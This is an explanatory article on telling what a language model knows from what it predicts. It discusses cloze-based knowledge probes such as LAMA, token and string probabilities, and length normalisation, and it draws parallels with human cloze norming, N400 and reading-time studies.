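# Telling what a language model knows from what it predicts next

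## What does a fill-in-the-blank test of a language model measure?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. In the process, it stores a good deal of information about the world. A model that reliably predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is" contains, in some sense, a fact about France. Since 2019, researchers have tried to measure how many such facts a model holds by giving it sentences with a gap and checking which word it ranks highest. Psychologists call this a cloze task, and a sentence with a missing word or ending is a cloze prompt. But the ranking also depends on how people usually phrase things and on what else could sensibly fill the gap, and the model gives each word a single number that combines these influences with the stored facts.

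*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) lists the five most probable one-word completions of "The official language of Mauritius is" from BERT-large, a model Google released in 2018, with their log probabilities. English came first at −0.6, followed by French (−0.9), Arabic (−6.2), Tamil and Malayalam. If these are natural logarithms, BERT-large gave English a probability of about 55%, French 41% and Arabic 0.2%. The answer key had English, so the model's top answer counted as correct.

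The 41% for French may reflect which words tend to occur together. Many people in Mauritius speak French, so "French" probably occurs near "language" and "Mauritius" in a good deal of text, whatever the model has stored about the island's official language. BERT-large may also have stored nothing about Mauritius in particular and predicted both words from a loose association between former colonies and European languages. The list of probabilities is consistent with either explanation.

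### Tokens and probabilities

The fillers in that list are tokens, which *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines as words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. BERT's has about 30,000, and the one described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 201,088. For any text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These next-token probabilities add up to one, so a higher probability for one token leaves less for the others. After "The capital of Germany is", some probability has to go to "a", "one" and "the", because people write sentences like "The capital of Germany is one of the greenest cities in Europe". That leaves less probability for "Berlin", but it doesn't reflect any doubt about which city is the capital.

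Many answers take more than one token. For those a left-to-right model provides a string probability, the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The Statue of Liberty stands in" a model gives "New" a probability of 0.5, then "York" 0.9 after "New", and "City" 0.2 after "New York". The string "New York" gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and "New York City" gets 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. The longer name is no less true, but it scores lower because each added token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. In practice, people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains. This gives the same ranking and avoids very small numbers.

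### Which kind of model fills the gap

BERT is a masked model. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it by picking 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, hiding most of them, and adjusting the model until it could recover the originals from the words on both sides. They named the cloze task as their inspiration, so a fill-in-the-blank test closely resembles BERT's training. GPT models, and nearly all of today's chat systems, work from left to right and see only what comes before the gap. Given "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position", BERT can use the word "position" but a left-to-right model cannot, so a fair prompt for a left-to-right model puts the blank at the end.

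The product formula does not work for masked models either. The usual substitute is to hide each token of a complete sentence in turn and add up the log probabilities the model assigns to the hidden tokens. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) used this sum to rank true sentences against false ones, and it works for ranking. But the sum is not the log probability of the sentence, and they suspect this is the main reason masked models were so overconfident in their tests.

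The other distinction that matters is between base and post-trained models. A base model has learned only to predict text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that we can't treat its output as an honest attempt at a correct answer, because training rewarded only the likeliest continuation. Their example is a textbook that prints a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer and the words "The answer is incorrect because" is doing what it was trained to do. They are writing about reasoning, but their argument also applies to facts, because the training objective is the same. It matters less for well-known facts, where the likely word is mostly also the true one. People write that Paris is the capital of France far more often than they write anything incompatible with it. The tests depend on this overlap, which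 is missing where people write about something rarely, loosely or wrongly.

A post-trained model has been trained further on instructions paired with good responses, and usually on human preferences between responses. That training aims partly at correctness, so a question is a fair test, but completing a sentence is a less natural task than it was before. *Information Capacity* (2025), which compares models by how well they compress text, found that post-training makes them worse at predicting the next token of plain text. In an example from OpenAI's guide, GPT-4o mini was asked to complete "My least favorite TV show is" and put 62% of its probability on the token "My", presumably to begin repeating the whole sentence. The real continuations "one" and "the" got 18% and 5%. In a test of factual recall, the first token would then have measured mainly a formatting habit. Calderon, Ben-David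 and colleagues (2026) faced the same ambiguity in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, and gave their models a direct question after the original passage as well as a sentence to complete.

### The LAMA test

Later fill-in-the-blank tests follow the pattern of LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni and colleagues built in 2019. LAMA draws on four collections of facts, but most later work uses only the one from Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia. That collection has 34,039 facts covering 41 relations, such as place of death or official language. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Adolphe Adam, place of death, Paris). For each relation, the researchers wrote one template by hand. They filled in the subject, left the object blank, and had the model rank candidates for the blank. For "Adolphe Adam died in", the model gave Paris a probability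 of about 61% and London 3%. The researchers defined a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the missing object.

Several design choices affect what the score can mean. Every answer had to be a single token, because longer answers would have required decisions about search and length correction that would have obscured what was being studied. Every model ranked the same list of roughly 21,000 tokens, those shared by all the tested vocabularies, because a longer list makes it harder for the right answer to come first. Where a question had several right answers, the scoring removed all but the one being tested from the list before ranking. The headline figure is the share of prompts on which the right token came first, averaged over relations.

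BERT-large scored 32.3%. A conventional system for extracting facts from text reached 33.8%, but it was given sentences known to state the facts and generous help in matching names. The better of the two left-to-right models, Transformer-XL, scored 18.3%, though it had trained on about a thirtieth as much text, so the gap does not isolate the effect of reading in one direction. Results varied widely by type of relation. BERT-large got 74.5% on the two relations where each subject has its own object, including capitals, but 24.3% on those where subjects and objects pair up many to many. The score depends just as much on how highly the model must rank the right token to pass. The right token was among BERT-large's top ten in around 60% of cases and among its top hundred in 80%, so the measured share of "known" facts nearly doubles between first place and tenth, even though the model is the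 same.

These are 2019 figures for a 2018 model. On BEAR, a newer test in which the model chooses between complete sentences, Kissling and colleagues measured 19.3% for BERT-large and 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, a left-to-right model with eight billion parameters. Given the original Wikipedia passage as a lead-in, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 reproduced 95–98% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. The three tests differ too much for their percentages to be read as a single trend, but 32% is not a fair summary of what language models know.

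### Why a lower bound, and when

Petroni and colleagues called their score a lower bound on what the models know. They had noticed that a different template did better for some relations, and they compared this to querying a database. If the database files employment under "works-for", a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing, even though the record is there. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) explained in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a model may have learned a fact from sentences worded quite unlike the test prompt. BERT ranked Intel above Microsoft, the right answer, when given "DirectX is developed by", but put Microsoft narrowly ahead when given "DirectX is created by". Their automatic search for better prompts raised BERT-large's score from 32.3% to 39.4% with a single prompt per relation.

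This argument seems to show that a failed prompt does not prove ignorance, but it does not establish a lower bound on what the model knows, because that also requires correct answers to reflect knowledge. Petroni and colleagues reported that always answering with the most common object for a relation would score 22.0% on the same facts. They also conceded that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together without having "understood" the sentences that state the facts. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, a 2021 review of the field, lists later evidence that BERT can guess answers from shallow cues in the wording.

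LAMA's sample is also unrepresentative, so a bound that holds for its facts need not hold for facts in general. Its answers are single tokens, which are common words, so its places are mostly countries and big cities. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) introduced a test with 234 relations and answers of any length. Left-to-right models of the time reached 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on the new test, by a measure that penalises both missing and extra answers. Part of that drop must come from the models not knowing about obscure places such as small villages.

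### Two ways to be wrong

A fill-in-the-blank test can score a known fact as unknown or an unknown fact as known. One prompt from LAMA illustrates both errors. For "Pope Clement VII has the position of", the listed answer was "pope". BERT-large ranked "cardinal" first with a probability of about 9%, so the test marked it wrong, even though "Pope" and "pope" together had 16%. Combining the two spellings would have made the answer correct, but the model could have copied "Pope" from the start of the prompt without having learned anything about Clement VII.

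Some simple algebra shows how much hangs on the balance between these errors. Let $k$ be the share of the tested facts that the model has stored, $m$ the share of those stored facts that the test misses, and $g$ the share of the remaining facts that the model gets right anyway. Then

$$\text{score} = k(1-m) + (1-k)g$$

Two imaginary models are each tested on 1,000 facts. Model A has stored 450. The test misses 180 of these, and the model guesses 50 of the others correctly, which makes 270 + 50 = 320 right answers. Model B has stored 200. The test misses 20 of these, and the model guesses 140 of the others correctly, which makes 180 + 140 = 320. Both score 32%. For A, this is a loose lower bound on the 45% it has stored. For B, it overstates the stored facts by more than half. The score is at or below the stored fraction $k$ only if lucky guesses do not outnumber misses, $(1-k)g \le km$, and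 this cannot be checked from the score alone.

*Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) sorts the many improvements on the basic test by whether they alter the input, the model or the output. Three kinds are most relevant to the two errors. Changing the prompt format, for instance by asking a question or adding worked examples, aims to make the wanted answer the natural continuation. Asking for the same fact in many paraphrases shows whether the answer depends on a particular wording. Restricting the answers to a fixed set of candidates rules out irrelevant continuations but makes a lucky guess easier.

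## How does cloze norming separate predictability from comprehension?

Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze task in *Journalism Quarterly* in 1953 as a way to measure how readable a text is. He deleted words from a passage, asked readers to put them back, and counted how many they got exactly right. Higher scores meant a more readable passage. This approach treats filling the gap correctly as itself the evidence of understanding, and LAMA works on the same principle.

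Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, later used the task to measure how predictable words are. In a step called cloze norming, they ask many people to complete a sentence and calculate the share who wrote each word. This share, the word's cloze probability, describes the word in that context and does not grade the people who took part. The researchers then measure comprehension in other people, who see the whole sentence. They keep the two steps separate because people can easily understand words they would not have guessed.

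### A norming study step by step

Brothers and Kuperberg, in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* (2021), picked 216 critical words and wrote three sentences for each. The sentences for "glasses" all end with "she has to wear glasses in class", but they begin with "Her vision is terrible and", "She looks very different when" or "Her mother was adamant that". The researchers cut each sentence just before the critical word and asked people recruited online to type the first continuation that came to mind. Each person saw only one of the three fragments for a given word, and about 90 people completed each fragment. After the researchers corrected the spelling and counted singular and plural as the same word, an average of 91% of people had produced the critical word after the first kind of opening, 20% after the second and 1% after the third.

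Then 240 people who had not taken part in the norming read the full sentences one word at a time, pressing a key to bring up the next word. Nobody saw the same critical word twice. After a quarter of the sentences, they answered an easy question, such as whether people who had just lit a campfire and pitched a tent were going to sleep in a hotel. The researchers dropped 24 participants who got fewer than 75% of these right, and the rest averaged 95%.

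The computer recorded how long each word stayed on the screen. Since readers often slow down a word or two late, the researchers added up the times for the critical word and the two words after it. The totals were 933 milliseconds for the highly predictable words, 953 for the moderately predictable ones and 957 for those that almost nobody had guessed. Lowering predictability from 91% to 1% added 24 milliseconds to the reading time.

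The 95% covers all the sentences together, so it does not directly measure how well people understood the unpredictable ones, which made up only 72 of the 312 sentences each person read. If the questions were spread evenly and every mistake fell on an unpredictable sentence, people would still have answered about 78% of the questions on those sentences correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The true figure is probably much closer to 95%. A test that counted only the words readers could supply themselves would have missed nearly all of this understanding.

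### Brain responses and plausibility ratings

Questions are a coarse measure, and reading times show effort more than success. Many studies therefore record electrical activity from the scalp while people read. The voltage dips about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, a response called the N400. Researchers first reported it when they compared sentences like "He takes his coffee with cream and sugar" with versions that ended in "dog" (recounted in Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024, *Strong Prediction*). Every word produces an N400, but it is larger for words that fit their context badly. The higher a word's cloze probability, the smaller the dip, with correlations of about −0.9 in some experiments.

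Plausibility ratings are simpler. People read a complete sentence and rate how much sense it makes, given what they know about the world, without having to predict anything. Of all these measures, this one comes closest to testing whether someone knows a fact.

Predictable endings are almost always plausible, so researchers can separate the two properties only by comparing unpredictable endings. The standard design keeps cloze probability near zero and varies plausibility. *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading* (Quante, Bölte and Zwitserlood, 2018) used 150 German sentence pairs with three endings each. In one pair, a doctor x-rays Alice's broken leg and puts it in a cast, a wheelchair or a bird. Thirty-six people provided the cloze probabilities, eight others rated plausibility from 1 to 5, and 32 more read the sentences while the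 researchers recorded their brain activity.

| Ending | Example | Cloze probability | Plausibility (1–5) | Voltage at 300–500 ms (µV) | Voltage at 600–1,000 ms, back of the scalp (µV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | cast | 77% | 4.68 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Unexpected but plausible | wheelchair | under 1% | 2.96 | −1.54 | 1.38 |
| Implausible | bird | under 1% | 1.05 | −2.89 | 3.09 |

In the later time window, responses to the two kinds of plausible ending did not differ reliably, although 77% of people had predicted one kind and hardly anyone had predicted the other. Responses to the implausible endings were clearly different from both. This late response at the back of the scalp therefore seemed to depend on whether the sentence made sense, and the experiment detected no effect of how predictable the word was. The result replicated an earlier English experiment by DeLong and colleagues,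 which used different sentences.

The N400 window is harder to interpret. The N400 was larger for "bird" than for "wheelchair", even though both had a cloze probability of practically zero. The N400 may respond to plausibility as well as predictability. Or "wheelchair" may have been far more predictable than "bird", and 36 people were too few to show it. For example, if one person in 500 would write "wheelchair" and one in a million would write "bird" (both numbers are invented), a group of 36 would usually produce neither word.

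### Using a model to measure small differences in predictability

Michaelov and colleagues tested the second explanation with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. They measured predictability as surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

$$s(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context})$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds 1 bit. A probability of 1% gives 6.6 bits, and one in a million gives about 20. Surprisal therefore distinguishes between unlikely words that all score zero in a cloze norm.

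The study used 125 sentence openings with four endings each. For example, "It's hard to admit when one is" could continue with "wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened". Endings like "wrong" had an average cloze probability of about 50%, those like "incorrect" and "lonely" 2.3%, and those like "screened" 0%. People rated the first three kinds about equally plausible and the last implausible. The researchers then recorded the N400 in 50 people and tested which measures could account for its size. Adding the plausibility ratings to cloze probability and a measure of how similar the word was to its context improved the fit considerably, but adding them to GPT-3's surprisal did not help.

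The researchers conclude that plausibility may affect the N400 only because implausible words are also less predictable. That is a reasonable reading for the N400, but the same result is a problem for anyone who wants to separate what a model knows from what it predicts. GPT-3's surprisal correlated at 0.85 with ratings of implausibility but only at −0.33 with cloze probability. The model's probabilities already reflected much of what people know about which sentences make sense, so a researcher who uses a model's surprisal to control for predictability also removes a good part of that world knowledge.

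### When implausible words are easier to read

In *Explaining away the impossible* (Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke, 2026), 38 German participants read sentences that ended in a predictable word, an unpredictable but plausible word, or an implausible word. For example, "bike" was unpredictable but plausible after an opening about going to work in the rain, and implausible after one about writing down one's thoughts every evening. Participants took longest over the unpredictable but plausible words, even though longer reading times usually count as a sign of difficulty and one might expect implausible words to be the most difficult. The difference was small at the word itself and much larger at the full stop, which appeared on its own screen. In a later memory test, participants recognised 75% of the unpredictable but plausible words and 56% of the implausible ones.

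Haeuser and Kray had earlier found that people who were simply reading for comprehension read implausible words more slowly and remembered them better. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke instead asked participants after every sentence whether it was possible in principle, and half of their filler sentences ended in nonsense. They suggest that these participants learned to expect nonsense and dismissed it quickly, but worked harder to fit a surprising but sensible word into the sentence.

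People found that work hard. Under time pressure, they judged only 58% of the sentences with plausible but unpredicted endings to be possible, while a separate group with unlimited time accepted 84%. Some of the slowness could therefore come from the difficulty of the decision, but the pattern stayed the same when the researchers kept only trials with the intended answer. The comparison with predictable words is limited because participants had already produced most of those words once. A separate group of 90 people provided the cloze norms, which normally prevents this, but the participants also completed the same sentences before reading them.

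The disagreement between the two studies means that reading time has no fixed relation to comprehension. A short reading time can mean that the reader either understood or gave up immediately, and researchers need a second measure to tell which.

### How rare predictable words are

The sentences in these experiments are unusual because researchers wrote many of them to have one obvious ending. Luke and Christianson (2016), in *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, normed ordinary text instead. They took 55 short passages from news articles, popular science magazines and fiction, and had 470 people guess every word after the first, given the words before it. Each word received about 40 guesses.

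Content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) had an average cloze probability of 13%, and only about 5% of them had one above 67%. The actual word in the passage was people's most common guess for just 21% of content words. By LAMA's first-place rule, these people would have scored 21% on passages that college students can presumably read without trouble.

The wrong guesses were often partly right. When the next word was a noun or a verb, 72% of guesses were the same part of speech, and guesses tended to be related in meaning to the real word. In a second experiment with 84 other readers, Luke and Christianson tracked eye movements and found no sign that people slowed down when a different word had been more likely. By several measures, they read faster. This is consistent with readers partly preparing for many possible words instead of predicting just one. A score that checks only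 the top guess misses this partial preparation.

### What a cloze norm misses

The most basic weakness of cloze probabilities is that they come from a small number of answers, so a measured probability of zero often means only that too few people were asked. If each person has a chance $p$ of writing a certain word, the chance that none of $n$ people writes it is $(1-p)^n$. For a word with a true probability of 1%, this is 40% with 90 people and 67% with 40.

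Two of Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences illustrate the problem. Nobody wrote "hose" after "Over at the loading dock they needed a long" or "farm" after "My uncle is installing solar panels on his", so both words have a cloze probability of zero. Yet when the researchers used a large collection of British texts to estimate the probability of each word from the two words before it, "hose" got 0.2% and "farm" 0.0008%, a 250-fold difference. Two words of context are a poor basis for such an estimate, though, and these probabilities did not improve the researchers' predictions of reading times.

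A cloze probability of zero also has no logarithm, so researchers who want to compute surprisal from cloze data have to replace it with a small positive number. Brothers and Kuperberg added half a response. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, added one response to every word's count and a constant to the total. With the constant they chose, 200, a word that none of 90 people wrote gets 1/290, or 0.3%, and a word that all 90 wrote gets only 31%. This changes the probabilities drastically, but the exact constant made little difference to how well surprisal predicted reading times.

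Another weakness is that each person gives only one answer. Someone who writes "couch" may also have thought of "sofa", which the norm doesn't record. People also don't produce words in proportion to how often writers use them. Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, chose 300 four-word sentence openings that were common on the web and compared 134 people's completions with the words that followed those openings in a trillion words of web text.

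| Opening | Next word | Share in web text | Cloze probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key | role | 94% | 42% |
| In the winter and | spring | 66% | 40% |
| In the winter and | summer | 4.2% | 32% |
| It usually takes the | form | 34% | 1.5% |
| It usually takes the | cake | never seen | 8.3% |

On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was 0.52, or 0.59 when Smith and Levy used books instead of the web. People's answers were more varied than the real continuations. They favoured familiar words and words they associated with something in the opening, as "summer" goes with "winter".

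Smith and Levy then asked which set of probabilities better predicted how long 38 other people took to read the words. Cloze probability improved the predictions even after they controlled for the web and book counts, while the counts added nothing after they controlled for cloze. So at least part of the gap between people's guesses and real text seems to reflect what readers expect. The result held under further controls with the web data but not with the smaller book data. A base model learns from text like that in the third column of the table, so even a perfect one would not reproduce the fourth column.

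### Do model probabilities work better than human guesses?

Despite this gap, several studies have found that surprisal from a language model predicts reading times better than cloze probability does, and some researchers have proposed dropping the cloze task altogether. To find out where the advantage comes from, Nair and Oh compared the two using the smallest version of GPT-2 and six sets of reading times, including the eye-tracking data for Luke and Christianson's passages. GPT-2 surprisal was the better predictor on the four eye-tracking measures, but the difference was not reliable on the two measures from self-paced reading.

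They then made GPT-2 worse in three ways. First, they treated it like a group of people by drawing as many random words from it for each gap as there had been human answers, then computing probabilities from the counts. Second, they grouped words with similar internal representations into clusters and gave every word the probability of its whole cluster, so "couch" and "sofa" would score the same if they were in the same cluster. Third, they let the model assign probability only to common words. Each change made GPT-2's predictions of reading times significantly worse, and after the first change it no longer predicted them better than cloze did.

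This suggests that much of GPT-2's advantage comes from its finer-grained probabilities, which a larger group of people might also provide. It doesn't show that GPT-2's predictions resemble human expectations more closely than people's own guesses do. Nair and Oh warn that a model's probabilities might fit reading times for reasons unrelated to human prediction.

The choice of measure can also change a scientific conclusion. Brothers and Kuperberg tested whether reading time depends on probability itself or on its logarithm. Going from 91% to 20% adds 2.2 bits of surprisal, and going from 20% to 1% adds 4.3, so if surprisal determined reading time, the second step should have slowed reading about twice as much as the first. The first step added 20 milliseconds and the second added 4, which favours probability itself. Nair and Oh, using several datasets, found that the logarithm fitted better.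 They also cite a 2026 eye-tracking replication by Buggy and colleagues that reports a logarithmic effect. The question is still open, at least for self-paced reading, and it affects how much weight to give the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% word.

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models' predictions with human guesses. They used Pythia, a family of base models of different sizes, and human completions of 3,085 English sentences, with at least 100 answers per sentence. Their best model, which has 2.8 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.49 with cloze probability. Larger models matched people's guesses better, whereas earlier studies had found that larger models often predict reading times worse. This may be because guessing a word and reading it draw on different kinds of expectation.

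Even the best model gave too little probability to the answers people gave most often. Words that three out of four people wrote got about 25% from the model. The true gap may be wider, because Jacobs and Grobol counted only the first token of each answer, and a whole word can't be more probable than its first token. Part of the missing probability may go to words that start a longer phrase. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp", all of which end the sentence. A smaller Pythia model's top five predictions included "new", which needs a noun after it. But when the researchers counted only words that people had written and rescaled the model's probabilities to add up to one, the model still gave most of the likely answers too little probability.

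These models are all small by current standards and none is post-trained, so the mismatches may be larger or smaller in today's chat systems.

### A robin is not a bird

Cloze answers are slow and deliberate, while the N400 comes less than half a second after a word appears. The two disagree for some sentences, which shows that the N400 doesn't measure comprehension either. In 1983 Fischler and colleagues compared sentences such as "A robin is a bird" with "A robin is not a bird". Any adult knows that the second sentence is false, but the N400 to "bird" was small in both, smaller than to an unrelated word such as "tree" or "vehicle". It depended on whether the two nouns were related, not on whether the sentence was true.

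In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) used such sentences to test language models, because a model that relies on loose associations should fail on them in the same way as the N400. Ettinger built 72 sentences from Fischler's nouns and checked whether BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. BERT did so for 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones. After "A robin is not a", BERT-large's two most probable completions were "robin" and "bird".

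The negated sentences show that BERT preferred "bird" whether or not the sentence was negated. In the affirmative sentences, the right category was always among BERT's top five answers, and when it did not come first, the model had repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy". Someone who had seen only these affirmative results could easily have concluded that BERT knew what robins and daisies are.

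Nieuwland and Kuperberg wrote some negated sentences that people might actually say, such as one about smokers finding that quitting isn't very easy. BERT-large preferred the true ending for all of these, but for none of the less natural ones, such as a sentence saying that vitamins and proteins are not very bad. Ettinger suspects that statements like the natural ones were more common in BERT's training text. If so, predictability also explains the successes.

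Two more of Ettinger's tests use the same idea. In one, the reader must use the first sentence to infer how the second ends. A man complains that he can't get the red colour off his face after a woman kissed him, and asks her to stop wearing that "lipstick". People agreed strongly on the expected endings, with an average cloze probability of 74%. BERT-large ranked them first in 35% of cases, but it gave them a higher probability than two wrong alternatives, such as "mascara" and "bracelet", in 79%. In another example, snow had blocked the drive and a father handed his son something. BERT-large suggested a note, a letter, a gun, a blanket and a newspaper.

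The other test swaps who does what, as in "which customer the waitress had served" and "which waitress the customer had served". BERT-large gave the verb a higher probability in the sensible order for 86% of the items, but "served" was its top choice for both orders of this pair. Comparing a word's probability in two sentences can therefore show that a model uses word order even when its top answer is the same for both.

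These results describe models from 2018 and do not establish the limits of current ones. The method remains useful, and researchers have since applied negation to factual prompts as well.

### What carries over to language models

The most useful lesson from norming is to measure an answer's predictability separately from the ability being tested, and to include cases where the two favor different answers. For a test of factual knowledge, that means including true answers that the wording makes unlikely and false answers that it makes likely. Petroni and colleagues did not build LAMA around such cases, which is one reason its score can't separate stored facts from lucky guesses.

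The human procedure does not fully transfer to models, because a cloze norm pools answers from many people and a model has a single distribution. Suppose 70 out of 100 people complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 30 with "Sydney". The natural explanation is that about 70 of them know the answer and 30 don't, and one could check by asking each person again. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, drawing 100 answers from it would produce roughly the same counts, but those answers would not come from separate individuals who each know or don't know the capital. The 0.3 might reflect conflicting information in the model or how often people write about this common mistake.

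Testing a single language model also involves no second group. Psycholinguists use separate people so that guessing a word in the norming doesn't affect how someone reads it later. A model with fixed parameters carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so it doesn't have that problem. But if the same model provides the measures of both predictability and knowledge, they depend on the same parameters and training text, and an error in one may well appear in the other. Researchers could instead measure predictability from human guesses or from word counts in a large body of text. Smith and Levy's comparison suggests that these two measures would often differ on which answers are predictable.

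## Why can a known fact receive a low probability?

As the example of Berlin showed, other sensible continuations can leave little probability for a fact that a base model has stored. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model divides its probability as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Non-answers, such as "a popular place to study" | 0.40 |
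| "Canberra" | 0.25 |
| "the city of Canberra" | 0.05 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 |
| Other answers | 0.10 |

A test that looks up only the word "Canberra" records a probability of 0.25. Adding the longer wording brings the total for the right city to 0.30. If the researcher also removes the non-answers and rescales the remaining 0.60 to add up to one, Canberra's score rises to 0.50, double the original figure, with no change to the model. Sydney gets 0.33 and the other answers together get 0.17.

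Removing the non-answers multiplies every other probability by the same factor, so it cannot change which city comes first. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer can change the order. If the model had split its 0.30 evenly between "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra", each would have had 0.15, and Sydney would have come first with 0.20 until the two were added together.

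Rescaling also assumes that the discarded text is irrelevant to the question. Some of it is probably relevant, since a sentence that begins "The capital of Australia is a" can continue with "planned city called Canberra".

### Where the probability goes

Even when the prompt is a question, non-answers take up some of the probability, which leaves less for the correct answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) noted in *Surface Form Competition* that models often give a high probability to generic replies such as "I don't know".

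Some questions have several right answers. South Africa has three capitals, so a model that has stored all three and gives them equal probability can give each at most a third. Right answers can also differ in detail or in the kind of fact they give. "Barack Obama was born in" can truthfully continue with "Honolulu", "Hawaii", "the United States" or "1961". Adding the probabilities of these answers would be a mistake if the test is about the city, because a model could know the country without knowing the city.

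Synonyms divide the probability further, and a rare wording gets very little of it. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". But when Holtzman and colleagues replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" became the more probable answer, because people seldom write "U.S. of A." *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes the same penalty for rare words in today's multiple-choice tests. A test could reduce this penalty by giving each option the score of its best paraphrase.

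Longer answers also receive lower probabilities, as "New York City" did earlier. The usual remedy, length normalisation, is to divide an answer's log probability by its number of tokens or, as in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), by its number of characters. The choice can matter. Suppose "Canberra" is a single token and "Alice Springs" has most of the 0.10 probability on other answers, with 0.08 for "Alice" and 0.95 for "Springs" after it.

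| Answer | Probability | Natural log | Log per token | Log per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.17 |
| Alice Springs | 0.076 | −2.58 | −1.29 | −0.20 |

Averaging per token ranks Alice Springs above Canberra, because "Springs" is highly predictable after "Alice" and raises the average. Canberra comes out ahead if the average is taken per character instead. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) calls the choice of method partly arbitrary and notes that it affects how models rank.

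Adding up the probabilities of different wordings is difficult because someone must decide which wordings mean the same thing. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a language model for this, giving it ten sampled answers and a set of instructions. The instructions treat "Everest" and "Mount Everest" as equivalent, but not "Pacific Ocean" and "Atlantic Ocean". They also treat "Paris" and "The capital of France" as equivalent. To make that match, the grader needs the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If a test asked for the capital of France, the match would cause the empty answer "The capital of France" to be counted as correct.

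A list of wordings is also never complete, so *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) keeps a separate category for the probability that falls outside the declared answers. In the example above, that category would hold 0.50 if the declared answers were Canberra and Sydney. Reporting this figure next to the rescaled one shows readers how much of the distribution the researcher left out.

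### Next words, best answers and likely events

After all these adjustments, Sydney still has a probability of 0.33. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the probabilities are meant to estimate. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) distinguishes between estimating what text comes next, choosing the best response and estimating how likely an event is. Its example is a coin that lands on heads more than half the time. Suppose it does so 60% of the time (an invented figure).

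Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that predicts text should give "heads" a probability equal to how often the word comes next in sentences about such a coin. That could be well above 60% if writers favour the word, and models do lean towards heads even when the prompt states that the coin is fair. If the goal is instead to answer correctly, the model should answer "heads" every time. It will then be right 60% of the time, whereas answering "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% would make it right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The best response therefore gives "heads" a probability of 1, even though an estimate of the chance that the coin lands heads should be 0.6.

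The text probability matches the event probability only if writers report every outcome faithfully, and they often don't. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because yellow bananas are so familiar that people rarely mention their colour. If a fifth of sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney", a perfect text predictor should give "Sydney" a probability of 0.20, even though the capital is Canberra.

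Post-trained models can also give a high probability to an answer that is unlikely to be right. Suppose a model's best guess at someone's date of birth has a 30% chance of being right (again an invented number) and every other date has less. If its training rewarded accuracy, the model should give that date every time, so the date's probability will be close to 1. Wagner and Abend conclude that reading this high probability as confidence is a mistake. They think the overconfidence that many studies report in post-trained models comes from comparing two quantities that were never meant to match.

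The distinction is sound, but the overconfidence is weak evidence for it, because a model that was bad at judging its own reliability would show the same overconfidence. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state probabilities in its answer instead of computing them from tokens. They concede that stated probabilities are often inaccurate too, but cite evidence that these are better than the computed ones.

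### Message and wording

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, faced a similar problem with grammar. A grammatical sentence can be very improbable, so a low probability does not show that a model finds it ungrammatical. They treat the probability of a string $s$ as the result of someone choosing a message $m$ and then putting it into words, either grammatically ($g = 1$) or with an error ($g = 0$):

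$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

Here $P(m)$ is the probability that someone expresses the message. For instance, GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People mostly write about one moon, and this outweighed the grammatical error.

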